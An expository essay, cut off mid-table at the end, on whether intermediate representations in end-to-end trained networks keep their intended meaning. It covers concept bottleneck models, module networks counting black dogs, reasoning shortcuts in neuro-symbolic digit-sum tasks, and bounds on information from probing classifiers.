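# Whether intermediate representations in end-to-end trained networks retain their intended meaning

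## What it means for an internal representation to keep its meaning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It works in stages to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the answer to a question about the photograph. The result of each stage before the last is an intermediate representation, which is usually a list of numbers but sometimes a text. Designers often decide in advance what the numbers should mean. For example, one number may be meant to indicate whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, or a group of numbers may be meant to mark the dogs in a picture. The designers then adjust the weights of the whole network until its final answers are right. It is an open question whether the numbers still stand for bone spurs and dogs after that.

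The network can be split into an encoder g, which maps the input x to the intermediate representation z = g(x), and a head f, which maps z to the final output. The whole network then computes f(g(x)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this notation for a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. There g turns the X-ray into ten numbers, for bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and other signs that radiologists look for, and f turns those numbers into a severity grade. The intended meaning of each number includes both the property the designer assigned to it and the rule for reading that property from its value, for instance that a value above one half means "spur present".

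### Training on the final answer

To train the network, a designer picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the output lies from the correct answer. If the output is a count, the loss could be the square of the difference. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps: for every weight, the procedure computes how the loss would change if the weight grew slightly, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For a weight w in the encoder, this computation has to pass through the head, by the chain rule of calculus:

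∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂w)

The final answer influences the encoder's training only through the factor ∂L/∂z, which measures how a change in z would alter the loss given the current head. This factor contains no term for what z was meant to represent.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described this procedure for networks with "hidden" units. They noted that the task does not specify the desired states of these units, so the learning procedure has to determine what they represent. One of their networks completed facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", it had to activate the names of Colin's aunts. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the remaining four right. In the layer of six units that encoded the person, one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians,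 another encoded the generation, and another the branch of the family. Nobody had assigned these meanings, and if a designer had labelled the nationality unit "generation" in advance, the label would have been wrong but the network would have worked just as well.

End-to-end training means adjusting all parts of a network together to reduce a loss, in the pure case a loss on the final output alone. Intermediate supervision adds a training signal that specifies what z should be. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues had radiologists' assessments c of the ten signs as well as the grade y, and one of their methods minimises the sum

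L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)

L_Y penalises wrong grades, L_C penalises wrong signs, and λ sets the weight on L_C. When λ is zero, training is purely end to end.

### Counting black dogs

The problem is easy to see in neural module networks, which designers assemble from small trainable parts, called modules, to follow the steps of a question. For "how many black dogs are there?" the steps are count(filter[black](find[dogs])). *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) studied programs of this kind. An object detector first draws boxes around the things in the picture. The find module then outputs, for each box, a probability that it holds a dog. The filter module takes those probabilities and the word "black", and should leave a high probability only on the black dogs. The count module turns the filtered probabilities into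 a number.

Suppose a picture has four boxes, containing two black dogs, a brown dog and a black cat, in that order. The designer expects find to mark the dogs with 1, 1, 1, 0 and filter to keep the black ones with 1, 1, 0, 0, which gives a count of 2. But find could output 1, 1, 0, 0 itself, leaving filter nothing to remove. The count would still be 2, and the loss would be the same because it depends only on the count.

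This can happen because modern language encoders give each word a vector that depends on its neighbours, so the vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" may already encode the colour, and find can respond to it. The final answer also provides little feedback about individual boxes. If count adds up the probabilities it receives and gets 3 instead of 2, a squared loss applies the same correction to every box's probability and doesn't single out the brown dog. Training over many pictures does separate one box from another, but by whatever improves the count. Subramanian and colleagues show a trained network in which find had taken over filter's work in this way and missed a dog, although the final answer was correct.

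### Present, placed as intended, used as intended

Let find be the encoder, and filter and count together the head. The statement that find "still finds the dogs" could mean any of three claims, which people often conflate.

- The information is present: from find's output, one can work out which boxes hold dogs.
- It is placed as intended: the designer's own reading rule works, so that a number above one half marks a dog and a lower number marks something else.
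- It is used as intended: filter and count take the positions of the dogs from find's output and reach the answer by way of them.

Information that is missing from find's output can't be correctly placed there or taken from it. Otherwise, the claims are independent of one another. The table describes what five networks do with the picture above. All five return a count of 2.

| Output of find (black dog, black dog, brown dog, black cat) | What the head does | Present | Placed as intended | Used as intended |
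| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | filter removes the brown dog, count adds up the rest | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | filter treats 0 as "dog" and keeps the black ones | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | count ignores these numbers and works from the image | yes | yes | no |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | filter passes on whatever exceeds one half | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | filter passes everything on | in part | no | no |

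Milder versions of the reversed code, in which 0 means "dog", are common. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a trained network will often match a high-level algorithm only after some translation, such as a rotation. A rotation changes the axes, which can spread each property over many units without losing any information. Anyone who inspects a single unit by the original rule will then find it hard to interpret, although the head may be using the information well.

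The network whose count module ignores find could result from a real design choice. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a flexible count module with access to the boxes' visual features can itself learn to do what find and filter are meant to do. A designer could pre-train find on labelled dogs, attach such a count module, and end up with a find module whose output is correct but doesn't affect the count.

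The network that outputs 0.3 for the brown dog and 0.1 for the cat keeps some information about the brown dog. A person who lowered the threshold to 0.2 would recover all three dogs, but the head discards this information. With the output 1, 1, 0, 0, the brown dog and the cat have the same number, so no reading rule can tell them apart. Presence is a matter of degree, and the table has "in part" for this output because it still correctly marks the black dogs as dogs, which is better than a guess.

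When the find module outputs only black dogs, we also can't tell from the final answers whether the filter module still removes brown dogs or now passes everything on. To find out, we can set the brown dog's number to 1 by hand. The count will be 2 if the filter module still works and 3 if it passes everything on. Changing a representation by hand and observing the output is called an intervention.

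In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding proposes that a pattern of internal activity represents a property if it bears information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can in principle be wrong about a given input. The first two conditions correspond closely to "present" and "used". Placement has no counterpart, presumably because Harding's examples are language models, for which nobody set a reading rule beforehand. The third condition separates a mistake from a change of meaning. If a find[dogs] module overlooks a dog in deep shade, it has made a mistake about dogs, but if it leaves out every dog that is not black, its output has come to mean "black dog". A module that misses half the brown dogs would be a borderline case. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that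 Harding's account ties representation to one task at a time and so loses generality. This seems less of a problem for designed modules, because the designer has already fixed the task.

### Probes

To test whether information is present, researchers mostly use a probe, also called a probing classifier. They freeze the trained network, run it on a set of inputs and record the intermediate representations. They then train a small separate model to predict some property from these recordings, here whether a box holds a dog, and score it on examples it has not seen. The small model is typically linear, though some researchers allow one or two hidden layers, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). Because the probe learns its own reading rule, it would do very well on the reversed code, where the designer's rule fails on every box. But researchers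 train the probe separately from the original network, so its success does not establish that the network uses what the probe found, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. Converting a probe's score into an amount of information is a separate mathematical question.

### Why the meaning matters

Debugging is the most obvious reason to want intermediate outputs to keep their intended meaning. If a network counts three black dogs where there are two, an engineer would like to check the outputs of the find and filter modules to see where the error arose. That works only if each output means what its module's name suggests. Subramanian and colleagues note that when several steps have collapsed into one module, it is hard to tell which module is at fault. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that engineers of self-driving cars have valued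 separate modules because they can pinpoint the one that malfunctions.

A meaningful intermediate step also lets a person correct the network before it computes its final output. A radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact could correct the bone spur value and have the head recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this on networks trained with intermediate supervision. Replacing two of the ten predicted signs with their true values reduced the typical error in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. If the "bone spur" value stood for something else, the same correction could make the grade less accurate.

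Intended meaning also matters when checking the reasoning behind a right answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its "red light" output also responds to pedestrians, the car still drives correctly. But when it stops for a person and there is no red light, its explanation may cite one. A formal proof that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" output is active also gives little assurance if that output has the wrong meaning too. The driving itself can go wrong when the rule changes, for example to let the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is there.

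Parts with known meanings can also reduce the testing needed to establish safety. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) notes that confirming a failure rate of ε by testing the whole system takes on the order of 1/ε examples. Suppose that a certain accident requires three parts to fail at once, that each fails once in a million cases, and that earlier failures raise the chance of the next by at most a factor of 1.1. The accident then has a probability of at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and tests on some millions of examples can support that figure. It is a strong assumption that the failures are nearly independent. The argument also requires testers to recognise when each part fails, which they cannot do for a module whose meaning is unknown.

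### Why designers train end to end anyway

Labels for the intermediate steps cost money and are often unavailable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who argue for separate modules, acknowledge that end-to-end training doesn't need them. To train a network to count the black dogs in a picture, for example, someone has to record the number of dogs but doesn't have to draw a box around each one.

Accuracy is the other reason. When engineers build modules separately, each module's errors pass to the next, and the measure used to tune a detector may have little to do with good driving. A module may also discard details that a later one needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents end-to-end driving as a response to these problems. Training the whole system together lets the network learn intermediate representations that suit the whole task. *The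 Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that by 2024–2025 such systems had begun to surpass modular ones in driving performance and passenger comfort.

Requiring a network's intermediate numbers to have a set meaning sometimes reduces accuracy, but not always. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, a network trained purely end to end misidentified 17.5% of birds, against 19.9% for the best of the networks that had to base their predictions on supervised concepts. On knee X-rays, supervision slightly improved accuracy, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 for end-to-end training.

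Guan and colleagues call the term "end to end" overloaded because many current driving systems described that way keep structured intermediate representations and train some of them with separate labels. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training signals flow back through all the components. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which the company uses to validate the system while it drives. If such an output does mean "pedestrian", that meaning may not have come from the final driving loss.

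## Theory: what the final loss leaves undetermined

In most tasks, many intermediate representations lead to the same final answers. The final loss is equally low for all of them, so it does not fix the representation's meaning. In a few tasks, only one representation leads to the right answers, and training on those answers fixes its meaning without anyone labelling the intermediate step.

### Recoding a representation

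Let T be any invertible map on the representation, meaning a recoding that a second map T⁻¹ can reverse. Replace the encoder g by T∘g, which computes g and then recodes the result. Replace the head f by f∘T⁻¹, which reverses the recoding before it does anything else. The new network computes

f(T⁻¹(T(g(x)))) = f(g(x))

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any loss that depends only on the output is the same for both, and collecting more data won't help distinguish them. The reversed dog code, in which 0 means "dog", is the case T(z) = 1 − z.

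Since T is invertible, the recoded representation carries the same information as the original, though that information may no longer be placed as intended. However, the encoder can discard information if the head gives the same output for two different values of z. It can then replace both with a single value without changing any final answer.

All this establishes only that the losses are equal. Which solution a network ends up with depends on several other things.

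If a designer sets the head by hand and leaves it untrained, it can't adapt to a recoding. The only recodings that preserve the answers are then the head's symmetries, meaning those with f(T(z)) = f(z) for every z. A trainable but weak head rules out fewer recodings. If it only takes weighted sums, it can reverse a rotation or a change of scale, but not a recoding that cubes each number. The encoder's architecture also limits what the representation can mean, since a part that receives only the left half of a picture can't learn to describe the right half.

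The starting weights matter too. Suppose a designer first trains the encoder on labelled dogs. As long as the counts are correct, the final loss produces no gradient that would move the encoder away from that solution or return it there after a drift.

Gradient descent also reaches some zero-loss solutions more readily than others, and engineers often add penalties that favour some of them. A common one is the sum of the squared weights. In the smallest possible network, z = b·x and the output is a·z, where a and b are single numbers. The weights affect the output only through their product ab, and for a given product, a² + b² is smallest when a and b have the same size. The penalty therefore fixes the scale of z but not its sign. With many linear units, the penalty doesn't determine the rotation of z, because a rotation doesn't change a sum of squares.

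Finally, training one encoder on several tasks stops it from merging inputs that any of the tasks distinguishes. It does less to determine where the encoder represents each piece of information, since each task's head, if trainable, can learn to reverse the same recoding.

### Two bits and an adder

A small example shows how much freedom remains even with a fixed head. The input is a picture of two handwritten symbols, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their values are c1 and c2, and the target is y = c1 + c2. The encoder outputs two numbers, z1 and z2, and the head adds them. The designer intends z1 to represent c1 and z2 to represent c2, and reads either output as 1 if it is above one half.

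The table lists four encoders. All of them have zero loss.

| Encoder | Output for the bits 00, 01, 10, 11 | Designer's reading of c1 correct | Designer's reading of c2 correct | Both bits recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended: (c1, c2) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Swapped: (c2, c1) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Shifted: (c1 + 1, c2 − 1) | (1, −1), (1, 0), (2, −1), (2, 0) | 50% | 50% | yes |
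| Collapsed: (c1 + c2, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | 75% | 50% | no |

The swapped and shifted encoders are recodings of the intended one, so a probe could recover both bits from them (the next section works out the probe losses). The collapsed encoder gives the same output for 01 and 10, so no reading rule can distinguish those inputs. Yet it does better on the designer's reading of c1 than the swapped and shifted encoders, which lose no information.

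Any encoder of the form (c1 + h, c2 − h) has zero loss, where h can be any function of the picture. In the four rows of the table, h is 0, c2 − c1, 1 and c2, but it could also be the thickness of the pen stroke.

As with the dog counts, the gradient of a squared loss on a sum applies the same correction to every term. If gradient descent acted on the two numbers directly, the difference z1 − z2 would stay where the starting weights had put it. In a real network, pictures share weights, so the difference does change during training, but the loss doesn't push it toward any particular value.

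Restrictions on the encoder can rule out many unintended solutions. If each unit can output only 0 or 1, the shifted and collapsed encoders are impossible because they use the value 2. The bits 00 must give (0, 0) and 11 must give (1, 1), but 01 and 10 can each give either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Four encoders remain: the intended one, the swapped one, and two that give 01 and 10 the same output.

Now suppose one small network reads each symbol separately, so the same function a applies to both. Then a(0) + a(0) = 0 and a(1) + a(1) = 2, which forces a(0) = 0 and a(1) = 1. Only the intended encoder satisfies these equations, even if a may output any number. Marconato and colleagues give this task as an example in which the final answers alone determine the concepts.

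### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers have analysed this ambiguity most fully for neuro-symbolic systems. In these, a trained encoder outputs concepts, such as digits or "red light", and a head made of fixed logical rules derives the answer from them. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that still gives the right answers on the training data. To define it formally, Marconato and colleagues use a map α, where α(c) stands for the concepts that the network outputs when the true ones are c. The intended network has α(c) = c. Any other α is a reasoning shortcut if some encoder that the network can learn produces it, and if

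f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable maps that meet this condition, minus one for the intended map. If the data contain every combination and the encoder is unrestricted, each of the M combinations that share an answer can map to any of those M, so that answer contributes a factor of M^M. For the sum of two bits, one combination gives 0, two give 1, and one gives 2, so there are 1 × 2² × 1 = 4 maps and three shortcuts, as found above.

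If the answer is instead the exclusive or of the bits, which is 1 when they differ, two combinations lead to each answer, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 maps, 15 of them shortcuts. Using the same reader for both symbols leaves only one shortcut, in which the network swaps 0 and 1. If the answer is 2·c1 + c2, each combination has its own answer and no shortcut exists.

The number of such maps grows quickly. In one simplified driving task from the same survey, the car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The other seven combinations of these three concepts all mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps give perfect driving decisions.

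The ambiguity remains even though most of these systems output probabilities. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all concept combinations that produce it. Two digits that add up to 10 have nine such combinations, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. Moving probability among the nine leaves the loss unchanged.

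Marconato and colleagues review theorems on when minimizing the final loss guarantees the right concepts. If an unrestricted encoder feeds a head that maps several combinations of concepts to one answer, some encoder has zero final loss and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts, however much data there is. But many heads give a less certain answer when the encoder spreads probability over combinations with different answers. For these heads, ruling out the deterministic shortcuts counted above also rules out the probabilistic ones, so any network that reaches the lowest possible final loss has the right concepts.

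### Digit sums

The standard test bed for these ideas uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The network receives two images and learns from their sum. Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the data rules out every such misreading, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

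When the data include all pairs of digits and the same network reads both digits, no shortcut exists. Pairs of identical digits are enough to rule one out, because a network that read every 7 as a 4 would compute 7 + 7 as 8 instead of 14.

A second task on the same images can also help, depending on the task. Marconato and colleagues add to the two original sums the question of whether the first digit is larger. This rules out the misreading above, but still allows 4 to be read as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Adding the product of the digits instead of the comparison would still let a network exchange 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 in these two examples, because sums and products don't depend on order, although the paper states that only the correct reading remains. The sum, product and comparison together do fix all four digits.

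Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a slightly larger task called MNIST-Half, with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of labelling the digits fit these sums. One is correct, another maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3, and the third maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2. Both wrong labellings give two different digits the same label, so requiring a different label for each digit would exclude them.

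### Symmetries in the constraints

Training doesn't rule out exchanging 4 with 5, because addition doesn't depend on order. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) generalize this observation in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They treat the training task as a set of constraints on how the network may assign labels, and trace shortcuts to symmetries of those constraints.

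Their first example has four kinds of image, which the network must name 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each name once. The only other constraints on the names it gives, n0, n1, n2 and n3, are n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3. The names 0 and 3 must therefore go to one pair of images and 1 and 2 to the other, which can happen in two ways. No constraint connects the two pairs, so each can take its names in either order. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid namings, of which seven are shortcuts.

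If two names can be swapped without breaking any constraint, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that, when every name belongs to exactly one kind of image, a solution can be unique only if every such swap breaks a constraint. This condition isn't sufficient, though. Suppose three kinds of image form a cycle in which each name must be one more than the previous name, and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but moving all three names one step round the cycle breaks none, so the namings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid.

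A few concept labels can break a symmetry. In the cycle, one label is enough. In the example with two pairs, learning that n0 is 0 leaves two of the eight namings, and then learning that n1 is 1 leaves only the right one. In general, with r possible names and k shortcuts, breaking the symmetry takes at least log(k + 1)/log r labels, and some cases require one for every name in doubt.

The paper also counts shortcuts in eight benchmark tasks and reports 35 in MNIST-EvenOdd, which trains on sums of two even digits or two odd digits. Only one of these shortcuts gives every digit its own name. The other 34 lose information by merging digits, as the collapsed encoder did with 01 and 10. The even digits form one chain of equations and the odd digits another, so two labels, one for each chain, remove all 35.

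For BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 concepts, the count of shortcuts reached its cap of 10,000, and the repair procedure had to supply all 21 labels. A related driving task still had shortcuts after 100 rounds of the procedure. These counts may be too high for the driving tasks in actual training, because only a handful of synthetic examples were encoded and real data add constraints.

Deciding whether a set of constraints has a unique solution is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known, though the check took under a second on the benchmarks.

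### When the head is learned too

In all of these results, the head consists of hand-written rules. Takemura and colleagues explicitly exclude networks without such rules. But in most networks the head is trainable, so the final loss leaves more undetermined.

If a trainable lookup table replaces the adder in the two-bit example, it can attach any answer to each of the encoder's four possible outputs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The encoder then only has to give different outputs to inputs with different sums. It has four choices for the input 00, three remaining choices for 11, and two each for 01 and 10. That makes 48 possible encoders, compared with four under the adder, and half of the 48 give 01 and 10 the same output.

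Using a shared reader no longer determines what z1 and z2 mean either, because the reader can swap 0 and 1 throughout and the head can learn to compute 2 − z1 − z2.

A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of encoder and head that are each wrong but give the right answers together. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues analysed these shortcuts in 2025 for concept bottleneck models, the kind of network that grades knee X-rays via named signs. According to Takemura and colleagues' summary of the result, excluding all deterministic joint shortcuts also excludes the probabilistic ones and makes the concepts identifiable. This condition is hard to meet because, if the head can adapt to a swap of two concept names, the final answers don't determine which name belongs to which concept. Determining that takes something more, such as concept labels or a restriction on the head.

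### One labelled example per concept

How few labels would be enough in practice? Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested a method that needs as little as one labelled image per concept. Their encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. For each concept, the method averages the points of its labelled images to obtain a prototype. A new image then gets a probability for each concept that depends on its distance to the prototypes:

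p(concept j | image) = exp(−d_j²) / Σ_k exp(−d_k²)

Here d_j is the distance from the image's point to prototype j. Training combines the usual loss on the final answer with a loss that keeps labelled images near their own prototypes. Unlabelled images pass through the same encoder, so every update for the final answer also depends on which labelled examples an image resembles.

They tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd and on Kand-Logic, in which pictures of coloured shapes either follow a logical pattern or don't. They measured the F1 score on the concepts, which is high only if the network finds most cases of each concept with few false positives. The table gives the results for DeepProbLog, a system that connects a neural network to probabilistic logic rules.

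| Training | Concept F1, MNIST-EvenOdd | Concept F1, Kand-Logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | 4% | 25% |
| Encoder first trained on the labelled images and altered copies of them | 55% | 91% |
| Prototypes | 96% | 94% |

The middle row shows that nearly all of the improvement on Kand-Logic came from having labels at all, and prototypes added three points. But on the digits, how the labels were used made a large difference.

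Without labels, the network failed mostly by merging digits, using only about a third of the ten digit names. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also labelled every image of a 4 and every image of a 9. Because one is even and the other odd, these two labels in theory determine all the remaining digits. DeepProbLog's F1 was still 1%, but it rose to 96% when they added a term that rewards using all digit names equally often. So even when the final loss and the labels together have a unique solution, gradient descent may not find it.

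Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that prototypes reduce the number of possible shortcuts as much as labelling every image of the same concepts would. They assume that the answer follows from the concepts by a fixed rule, that an image determines its concepts, and that images of one concept form a cluster in the encoder's space, closer to one prototype than to any other. Clean digits and coloured shapes plausibly meet this last condition, but street scenes may not. On BDD-OIA, with 126 labelled images, F1 rose from 8% to 16%, and the spread between runs was about as large as the score. On Kand-Logic, F1 fell from 94% to 65% when one concept was unlabelled and to 42% when two were.

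A later replication by Galván-López and colleagues was less favourable. They ran the version of the method that uses the semantic loss, a penalty for outputs that violate the rules, from ten random starting points. On MNIST-EvenOdd, concept F1 was 83% with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 98% and one point in the original experiment. They attribute the spread to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. On Kand-Logic they obtained 82%, compared with 92% originally.

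Their own variant reached 96% on the digits, again with one labelled image per concept. They also trained a method to judge whether small sudoku boards were valid, without any labelled digits. It judged 76% of the boards correctly but recognised only 32% of the digits.

### How many examples, and whether training succeeds

Even where the final answers determine the concepts, learning the concepts from those answers can take many more examples. Marconato and colleagues report a guarantee by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth for a shared reader applied to k symbols. On the order of 1/ε^k examples are enough to bring the error rate on single symbols below ε, provided that k copies of one symbol never give the same answer as k copies of another. The exponent comes from a worst case in which a misreading shows up in the answer only when it affects all k symbols at once. If it affects one symbol in a hundred,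 it affects all k symbols in one example in 10,000 for k = 2 and one in a million for k = 3.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, find an exponential gap of a different kind. It comes from the general form of their argument about accidents that require several parts to fail at once. If there are T such parts and m test examples show no failure of any of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chance of the accident is at most

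(c · 4 log(T/δ) / m)^T

where c limits how much earlier failures raise the chance of the next one. The three-part example given earlier would need about 18 million examples at δ = 0.05. For a given m, the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of parts grows, whereas a test of the whole system can't support a failure rate much below 1/m.

The result depends heavily on how the paper describes accidents. In its main example, the car hits another vehicle only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the car fails to detect it. The paper assumes that vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others, because they are close and because unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road. That is reasonable for many scenes, but an overturned lorry across the lane would be an exception.

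The bound for the whole car also contains a leftover term for accidents that happen even though every part works, and this term is assumed to be close to zero. Testing that assumption to the same precision would again require an enormous number of tests of the whole car, so part of the difficulty remains in this term, which nobody measures.

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, asks whether gradient descent finds a solution at all. He built a module with 94 weights that receives one of ten symbols, passes it through only four units and must output the same symbol. One module learns this easily, but when he stacked several and trained them only on the final output, training time grew about tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

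In a second experiment he placed the modules on top of a standard digit classifier that reaches 99.3% accuracy by itself. With two added modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, no run learned anything. The four-module stack still failed when he started from a well-trained classifier, although training left the classifier's existing filters intact. He attributes these failures to the fact that the gradient for each module passes through all the others and carries little useful direction while they are untrained.

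The stack also illustrates the recoding argument. The designer intends every module to pass its symbol on unchanged, but a module could permute the ten symbols in any of 3,628,800 ways, as long as a later module reverses the permutation. Glasmachers makes the general point that designers of modular networks suggest a role for each module through the structure, but nothing in end-to-end training enforces it.

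These examples are arguably contrived, as Glasmachers largely concedes. He calls the work a position paper, says he did not aim for a realistic task, and describes his central claim about the future of end-to-end training as unproven. His modules contain narrow bottlenecks and no connections that bypass them, and engineers have since trained far deeper networks end to end. The experiments show that such training can fail on a simple task, but not how often it fails on the networks people build.

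He also made a narrower prediction that has held up better: end-to-end training in its 2017 form would not remain the only way to train complex systems. Many of the driving networks that Guan and colleagues describe are still trained with separate labels for their intermediate outputs.

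## How a probe's held-out loss measures information

Because networks with the same final loss can differ so much internally, researchers have to examine each network's representation directly, usually by training a probe to predict a property from it. The probe's average loss on held-out examples gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about that property. This bound does not show how hard the information is to extract, which is the subject of much of the later work on probes.

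### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a trained find module still distinguishes dogs from everything else. Let z be the module's representation of one box in a picture, and let c be 1 if the box holds a dog and 0 if it doesn't. In full, the probing procedure outlined earlier has these steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on a set of pictures and record z for every box, together with the correct label c.
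3. Split the recordings into a training, a validation and a test set. All boxes from one picture should go into the same set, because they resemble one another.
4. Train several probes on the training set. Each turns z into a probability q(c | z), and training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q(c | z) over the examples.
5. Compute every probe's cross-entropy on the validation set and keep the probe with the lowest.
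6. Compute that probe's cross-entropy on the test set and report it.

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. The loss on an example is zero if the probe gives the true label a probability of 1. It is 1 bit if the probability is one half and 2 bits if it is one quarter.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this procedure to BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. They probed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of different sizes, chose the one with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss.

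### Why the loss bounds the information

The entropy H(c) is the lowest average loss that anyone can reach by predicting c without seeing z. For a balanced binary property, where half the boxes hold a dog, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(c | z) is the lowest average loss that anyone can reach with z. The difference between them is the mutual information:

I(c; z) = H(c) − H(c | z)

A probe has only its own estimate q of the true probabilities p. Take a value of z for which 80% of the boxes hold a dog. A probe that gives "dog" a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.72 bits on these boxes. At 60% the loss is 0.85 bits, and at 99% it is 1.34 bits. No other figure does as well as 80%. Statisticians call the excess over the minimum the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and it is never negative. Averaging over all values of z gives

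E[−log₂ q(c | z)] = H(c | z) + E[KL(p(c | z) ‖ q(c | z))] ≥ H(c | z)

Subtracting both sides from H(c) gives the bound that Pimentel and colleagues use:

I(c; z) ≥ H(c) − expected held-out loss

If the property is balanced and the loss is 0.25 bits, the representation carries at least 0.75 bits about it. If the loss is 0.9 bits, the representation carries at least 0.1 bits, but it could still carry the full bit in a form the probe did not detect. A high loss is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing.

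The derivation assumes that the probe is fixed before it is evaluated on the examples, so the training loss gives no such bound. Suppose the labels are coin flips unrelated to z, and no two boxes have the same z. A large enough probe can memorise every training label and reach a training loss of zero, which would suggest that z carries 1 bit of information about the label when it carries none. On new boxes, the probe's expected loss is at least 1 bit. Choosing the best of 50 probes by validation loss has a similar but milder effect, because the chosen probe's low loss is partly due to luck, so the procedure needs a separate test set.

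The test loss is an average over a finite sample, but the bound applies to its expected value, so a measured value of H(c) minus the loss can exceed the true information by chance. The standard error of the test loss is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of the number of independent examples. If a probe is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.95 bits. The standard error is then about 0.1 bits with 100 independent test boxes and about 0.01 bits with 10,000.

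### Accuracy and loss

The probe in this last example has an average loss of 0.47 bits, so on a balanced property it demonstrates 0.53 bits of information. If it made the same guesses but always gave them a probability of 99.9%, its loss on each mistake would be almost 10 bits. The average loss would rise to 0.998 bits and the bound would fall to 0.002 bits, even though the accuracy would still be 90% and the representation wouldn't have changed. The researcher could restore the 0.53 bits by measuring the probe's accuracy on the validation set and lowering its probabilities to 90%.

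Two probes can also be equally accurate but demonstrate different amounts of information. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of boxes and gives every answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.72 bits, so it demonstrates 0.28 bits. Another probe, on a different representation, is certain and correct about 60% of the boxes and gives its answers on the rest a probability of 50%. It is also right 80% of the time, since it guesses half of the remaining boxes correctly, but its loss is 0.4 bits, so it demonstrates 0.6 bits.

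### Probing the four encoders

The four encoders for the sum of two bits all have zero final loss, because the head only adds their outputs z1 and z2. A probe for c1 can distinguish some of them, depending on its inputs and whether the researcher trains it. The table gives the held-out loss in bits for two retrained probes and the accuracy of a fixed readout, which applies the designer's original rule that z1 above one half means c1 = 1.

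| Encoder | Retrained probe on z1 and z2 | Retrained probe on z1 alone | Fixed readout of z1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
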